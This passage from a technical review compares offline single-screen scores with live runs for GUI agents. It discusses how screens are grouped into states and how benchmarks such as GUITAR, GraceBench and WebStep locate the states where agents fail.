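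UI-TARS-7B completes 33.0% of AndroidWorld's tasks and OS-Atlas-7B completes 12.1%, according to Lu and colleagues. XBOUND's width set also puts UI-TARS-7B ahead, by about nine points, but its depth set puts OS-Atlas-7B slightly ahead. On OSWorld with a 15-step limit, *UItron* reports 23.3% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and 18.7% for UI-TARS-7B. For this pair, the depth set matches the OSWorld order but the width set doesn't.

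Each set therefore gets one comparison right and one wrong. The OSWorld gap is small enough to be noise, OSWorld tests desktop software while XBOUND uses phone screens, and the model versions may not match exactly. This isn't enough data to tell whether per-state scores predict live success. A proper study would run perhaps 20 or 30 current agents on both kinds of test, in the same apps and with the same software around each model.

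### Which comparisons the scores support

Single-screen scores are useful for ruling out agents when they test a skill the task requires. If a heating app has only a slider for setting the temperature, and an agent almost never sets it correctly even with several attempts, there is little point in testing the agent live on that app. A middling overall score is much less useful for this. A developer who rejected every model that scored below 56% in the SOEval comparison would have kept Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which completed 13% of the live tasks, and rejected Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, which completed 52%.

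Offline scores also support comparisons between versions of one agent, as long as the prompt, action format and use of reasoning stay the same. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B suggest that a large offline gain on relevant screens usually comes with some live gain. They don't justify converting one into the other, for example by assuming that a six-point offline gain will mean a six-point live gain.

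Checking an update for regressions is probably the safest use of state-level evaluation. The old and new versions answer the same instructions on the same screens, so the tester can see which answers changed. If an agent used to find the shuffle switch and now taps the heart instead, the developer has a specific fault to investigate, even without knowing how often it would make a task fail.

But live performance can change even when the offline score barely does. Lu and colleagues list Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 22.0% on AndroidWorld in one row and at 14.9% with their own prompt in another. Even the SOP score, which is closer to a live test than a single-screen score, differs by less than a point between the two rows. A team that changed only the prompt could therefore lose a third of its live successes and see almost no change in its offline scores.

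The evidence doesn't support using single-screen scores to choose between unrelated agents, to estimate the share of tasks an agent will complete, or to predict how it will perform on much longer tasks. Answering those questions requires live runs, and more of them than developers usually report. Reliably detecting a five-point difference between two agents that each complete about two thirds of their tasks takes roughly 1,400 independent runs per agent, or about a dozen passes through AndroidWorld. Running both agents on the same tasks can reduce that number.

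## Finding the screens where runs fail

A developer can collect an agent's runs, group the moments that share a state, and measure how often the agent fails in each group, instead of choosing test screens in advance. Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks in the music app. Eighty runs reach a page of search results, and in 32 of them the agent picks the wrong song. Two runs reach the volume slider, and both go wrong. The slider has the higher failure rate, but fixing the agent's errors on the results page would save far more tasks. The runs also include screens that follow the agent's own mistakes, which human recordings mostly lack.

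This works only if different runs pass through the same states. *RewardFlow* (2026) describes a training method that links runs in this way and reports that successful and failed attempts at a task can share intermediate states. How many they share depends on what counts as the same state.

### When two screens are the same state

The strictest rule treats two screens as the same state only if their pixels are identical, so a new minute on the phone's clock creates a new state. XBOUND's scoring is almost this strict, since it treats each recorded screenshot as a separate screen.

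A looser rule compares which elements are on each screen and where they are. *SEE* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating training data, compares elements in stable regions such as the top and bottom bars. If enough of them match in appearance and position, the two screenshots count as the same screen.

The third rule groups screens by function. Two screens count as the same state if they let the agent take the same kind of step towards the same kind of goal. The pages for a phone and a pair of shoes may look different, but the user can buy the item on both.

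One results page in the music app lists a single recording of an obscure song. Another lists "Blue Train" in its original version, a live version and three covers. The pixel rule treats these pages as separate states, probably with one visit each, so the agent scores either 0% or 100% on each.

Under the other two rules they are one state, which mixes an easy case with a hard one. If an agent chooses correctly on 90% of the easy pages and 30% of the hard ones, it scores 60% over ten visits to each kind, which is not its accuracy on either. Another agent with the same skill would score 75% if it visited 15 easy pages and five hard ones.

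Lookalike items can make a target much harder for some agents to find. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents on sites where some items look like the target in a list and differ from it only on their detail pages. When the number of lookalikes rose from one to three, the two strongest agents kept roughly 90% of their success at finding the target, while the other four lost between 26% and 49% of theirs.

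Tools that look for bugs in websites face a similar trade-off. *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing* (2026) explains that treating equivalent pages as different wastes time on repeated tests, while treating different pages as the same leaves functions untested. These tools can usually ignore changes in content. *Neural Embeddings for Web Testing* (2023) classes pages that fill the same template with different data as near-duplicates, which add little to a test of the website. But for an agent that has to choose the right item, the data may be all that makes a screen difficult.

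A small visual change can also alter what the agent should do next. *ColorBench* (2025), an offline phone benchmark, gives the example of tapping "Add to Cart", which may barely change the layout. A sensible compromise is to group screens by function, record details such as the number of similar results or items in the cart, and split a group if its failure rate clearly depends on those details.

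### How GUITAR builds its graph

*GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as XBOUND, groups screens by function. It scores eight agents on recorded steps from three AndroidControl apps (Maps, Kitchen Stories and CNN) and three websites in Mind2Web, a dataset of recorded web tasks. The study shows how to group screens and locate failures, but without live runs it can't show what agents do after their own mistakes.

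For each app or website, Qwen2.5-VL-72B turns the recordings into one graph:

1. It describes each screenshot in words.
2. It rewrites each recording as a chain of states with general names, such as "product detail page" instead of "iPhone 15 detail page".
3. It merges the chains into a graph in which states are points and actions are arrows between them.
4. It rewrites the original chains with the graph's names, because the same kind of page may have received different names in different recordings.
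5. It assigns each screenshot to a state, using the goal, the earlier actions and the action that the demonstrator took next.

For the main analysis, people then corrected the assignments. They changed none for CNN, about a quarter for Maps, and 21% to 24% for the three websites. The corrections hardly affected which states had the most failures. The automatic and corrected rankings correlated at 0.99 for the phone apps and 0.94 for the websites.

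Because the fifth step uses the goal and the next action, it can assign two copies of the same screen to different states. A music player screen might count as "start a search" in one task and "change playback settings" in another. This is useful for finding difficult steps, but a tester who wants to try many instructions on one state needs a definition of a state that doesn't depend on the instruction.

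GUITAR measures the share of visits to a state on which the agent acts correctly, and the same share for each arrow. The arrow scores are useful when a state involves several kinds of action. On the music app's search page, one agent might always type the title correctly and then choose the wrong result, while another always mistypes the title but chooses correctly when given the right list. If each action accounts for half the visits, both agents score 50% on the state, and only the arrow scores show which action to fix.

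### Failure-prone states in GUITAR

On average, 20% of the states accounted for 60.4% of the failures. This is less striking given that the automatically built graphs had only seven to 17 states each, so 20% is roughly one to three states. Visits are also uneven. In the three apps and websites with published figures, the busiest quarter of states received 52% of the visits on average, so an agent that failed at the same rate in every state would have about half of its failures there. Zhang, Bai and colleagues compare the failures with an even spread across states, but comparing them with the spread of visits would better show whether some states are unusually hard.

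Ranking states by failure rate avoids this problem, but the rates for rarely visited states are unreliable. The least visited quarter of states received only 4% of the visits. In one experiment, the researchers flagged states with an error rate above 60%. A state with three visits would be flagged 35% of the time even if the agent's true error rate there was 40%.

That experiment tested whether knowing the flagged states was useful. A small model received the history of successes and failures around a state and suggested the next subgoal to the agent. Suggestions at flagged states raised step accuracy by 2.8 points, while suggestions at every state lowered it by 3.2. When the researchers built the graph from two thirds of the recordings and tested on the rest, suggestions at flagged states still added 1.88 points. Results improved in 17 of 36 combinations of agent and task set, stayed the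 same in 16 and fell in 3.

So the weak spots carried over to new recordings to some extent. But suggestions at every state also disturb steps the agent would have got right, so any scheme that gave fewer suggestions might do less harm. The experiment needed another control that gave the same number of suggestions at randomly chosen states.

GUITAR also shows that agents with similar averages can do worst on different screens. The SFT and DPO versions of UI-TARS-7B score less than a point apart on XBOUND's width set. In Maps, the page showing the route was among the worst states for the SFT version but not the DPO version, while the reverse was true of the page for entering a starting point.

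### Graphs from demonstrations and exploration

*ElderBench* merges human demonstrations into a task graph, matching screens mainly by structure: page signature, fixed pieces of text, the app's package name and interface components. Every human action becomes an arrow in the graph, and an agent's action counts only if it matches an arrow leaving the current state. *ElderBench* uses its graphs to judge whether the agent passes a task, while GUITAR's graphs combine many tasks in the same app to show where failures are concentrated.

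ElderBench examined the causes of failure separately, by reading all 63 failed live runs of the phone agent AutoGLM. In 57% of them, the agent misunderstood the request or kept trying something impossible. In another 33%, it planned badly or lost track of its progress. Only two runs failed mainly because of a misplaced tap or a badly formed action. A graph of failing screens would have shown where these runs went wrong, but not that most of the failures began with the request.

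GraceBench, the live phone benchmark from Zhang, Liang and colleagues, takes a third approach, in which an agent explores each app beforehand and people review the resulting graph. Runs are analyzed one transition at a time, meaning the screen before an action, the action and the screen after it. The AI evaluator matches both screens to the graph before it labels the transition. On 3,487 transitions, its agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, was between 0.77 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

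The main measures are:

- **Deviation rate:** the share of steps labelled as deviations from the task's accepted routes.
- **Loop burden:** the share of steps that the agent spends in loops, counting only runs that contain one.
- **Recovery ability:** the average score for departures from the route, where a return after *n* steps scores 1/*n* and no return scores 0.

If an agent leaves the route three times, returning after one step the first time, after two steps the second time and never the third time, its recovery ability is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.5.

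With detailed instructions, agents deviated on 8.9% of steps in successful runs and 30.7% in failed ones. Loops occurred in 21% of successful runs and 65% of failed ones. The models also failed in different ways. UI-TARS-1.5-7B deviated on about half of its steps, while in runs that contained a loop, Qwen3.8-27B spent about three quarters of its steps looping. When the researchers split the tasks into random halves, the models ranked almost identically by deviation rate in both halves, with average correlations above 0.9. Deviation rate therefore seems to reflect a lasting difference between the agents.

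GraceBench's states are too fine to measure individual screens well. Its ten graphs contain 2,909 states because it counts screens with a different open dialog, selected tab or scroll position as separate states. The human check drew on 34,767 transitions from nine models, which would be 1.3 transitions per model for each state if they were spread evenly. Real visits cluster around the tasks' routes, but a reliable failure rate for each screen would still require merging many states or collecting far more runs.

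### Recording the exact state

Matching screenshots to states always involves some guesswork. Chung and colleagues avoid it with WebStep, a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on ten websites that they built themselves. Each page displays an underlying record, so the software can track exactly where the agent is and which facts it has seen. The same results page counts as a different state once the agent has opened one of its items. This captures part of the hidden state that a screenshot leaves out.

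The researchers call finding the right item "exploration" and completing the task after that "execution". Exploration counts as successful if the last item the agent opened before its first attempt at the final action was the right one.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Exploration success | Execution success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% |
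| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% |
| OpenAI CUA (GPT-5.4) | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% |
| Claude CUA (Sonnet 4.6) | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% |

The three small agents each complete between 34% and 37% of the tasks, but for somewhat different reasons. UI-TARS finds the target 5.9 points more often than GUI-Owl but, after finding it, finishes the task 4.7 points less often.

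The second difference may not mean that UI-TARS is worse at execution, because the agents didn't face the same tasks at that stage. UI-TARS found the target on more tasks, and the additional ones may have been harder to finish. If it matched GUI-Owl's 78.6% completion rate on the tasks where both found the target, a rate of about 40% on the additional ones would account for the whole gap. Comparing the agents only on the tasks where both found the target would test this.

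WebStep also compares successful and failed runs of the same task and finds the last state they share. When the failed run took a wrong turn there, opening an item was the most common wrong step for every agent. GUI-Owl used a filter in 31% of such cases, while Fara and UI-TARS went back to searching in about 30%. But an agent may choose a different valid route and go wrong several steps later, so the point where two runs separate isn't always where the mistake happened.

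### How runs compare with frozen screens

Live runs weight each screen by how often the agent reaches it, so a developer can see which faults cause the most failed tasks. They also show whether the agent recovers from mistakes. Tests on frozen screens give every agent the same questions, and the tester can include rare but important screens, such as a payment warning.

Studying a rare screen through full runs takes many runs. A screen that appears in 2% of runs is reached about four times in 200 runs. A reasonably precise estimate of its failure rate requires about 80 visits, which would take about 4,000 runs.

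Runs also make it harder to tell which screen caused a failure. If an agent mistypes "Blue Train" and then finds only the wrong songs, the results page will look failure-prone even though the mistake happened on the page before. *TraceGraph* (Nian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem with agents that use tools, write code and search the web. It pooled runs from five models into a graph and marked regions associated with poor outcomes. Human reviewers judged 36% of a sample of these regions to be exploration rather than dead ends, so an agent can pass through a marked region while doing something reasonable.

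### Testing failure-prone states with many instructions

Combining the two methods would keep the realistic choice of screens and make the causes of failure easier to separate. A developer would first run the agent on ordinary tasks and save each screenshot with its history. They would then group the screens by function, use half of the runs to choose the states with the most failures, and use the other half to check that those failures weren't due to chance. The test should also include some states where the agent usually succeeds, for comparison.

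The developer would then save several screenshots from each state and write new instructions for them. Ten states with four screenshots each and five instructions per screenshot would make 200 items. The instructions should include the original task, commands for other controls and a plainer wording of the original. The plainer wording helps test whether the state is hard for the agent, since a state may look failure-prone simply because users arrive there with vague requests. When *ElderBench* rewrote 100 requests as explicit commands and kept the tasks and devices the same, AutoGLM's completed tasks rose from 37 to 61.

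The pattern of errors would suggest what to investigate:

| Result on the frozen screens | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Most instructions fail | Reading this kind of screen |
| Only instructions for one control fail | Recognising or hitting that control |
| The original fails but a plainer wording works | Understanding the request |
| Instructions work without the run's history but fail with it | Using the history |
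| Everything works | An earlier mistake, a random slip or a problem that appears only live |

No published study appears to have done all of this. GUITAR finds failure-prone states but tests them only with the tasks in its recordings. XBOUND tries many instructions but doesn't choose its screens from an agent's failures.

The closest published test is GUI-RobustEval, from *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* by Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026). They collected failed desktop runs, and experts located the action that caused each failure. The benchmark's 1,216 test cases recreate those situations on a live system, including the mistaken steps and their history, and let another agent take over. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 34.2% of tasks when it took over one step after the mistake and 23.3% when it took over five steps after. Qwen3-VL-Plus's completion rate fell from 46.1% to 33.5%.

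This starts every agent from the same mistake, which ordinary live runs can't do. But each case keeps its original task, so a failure doesn't show whether the agent could have handled other instructions on that screen. Recreating live situations also takes a lot of work, because people had to confirm that each replay reached the same state. The frozen part of a combined test would need only saved screenshots and histories, and someone to decide which actions are correct for the new instructions.
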